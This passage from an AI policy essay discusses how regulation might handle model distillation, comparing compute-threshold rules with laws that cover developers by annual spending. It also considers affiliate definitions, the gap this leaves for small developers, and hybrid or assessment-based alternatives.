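A company could respond by offering a student model only in the United States or making a version with less teacher text for Europe. Maintaining two versions would cost more than keeping one set of records, so companies with many European customers will probably keep records that satisfy EU rules.

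### Regulating developers instead of models

Attribution matters much less if the law applies to a company because of its total spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Moving compute from student to teacher, keeping the teacher secret or adding a tiny student would not change this total. The law could require the company to report major new capabilities at regular intervals for every model it trains, stores or deploys, so nobody would have to decide where one model ends and another begins.

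One objection is that a company could split itself into several smaller ones. Courts and regulators already treat companies under common control as one in banking and labor law, and SB 53's definition of an affiliate, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, uses the same idea. That definition would not cover an independent supplier that trained a teacher and sold the teacher's text, although the price paid for the text would count as spending.

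A more serious weakness is that this approach misses small developers. The example teacher and student together cost about $36 million in computing, far below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread well beyond the leading companies, and distillation is one way they could spread. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written after the veto of SB 1047, notes that models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4 on key benchmarks within 18 months.

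A mixed rule would deal better with distillation. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention one that would cover any developer that has trained at least one model above a compute threshold, and would regulate that developer's activities as a whole. With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the example teacher would bring its developer under the law, and the developer would have to consider the student's risks too. An unrelated company that trained on the same teacher's text would still not be covered, so the regulator would also need the power to designate individual models by capability, a power the EU has.

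American law could move in this direction. The FRONTIER Act's duties depend on the developer's size, according to Office of Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) discusses design choices for California's law, including which companies it should cover.

A narrower change could target the unreleased teacher by leaving its training out of the student's count only if it had gone through a risk assessment. In the example, the student's count would be 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP with an assessed teacher and 5.14 × 10^25 with an unassessed one. The developer could lower the count by having the teacher assessed, which is what a regulator would want. The rule would have to treat outside teachers separately, because a company that buys text usually cannot make the seller assess its model.
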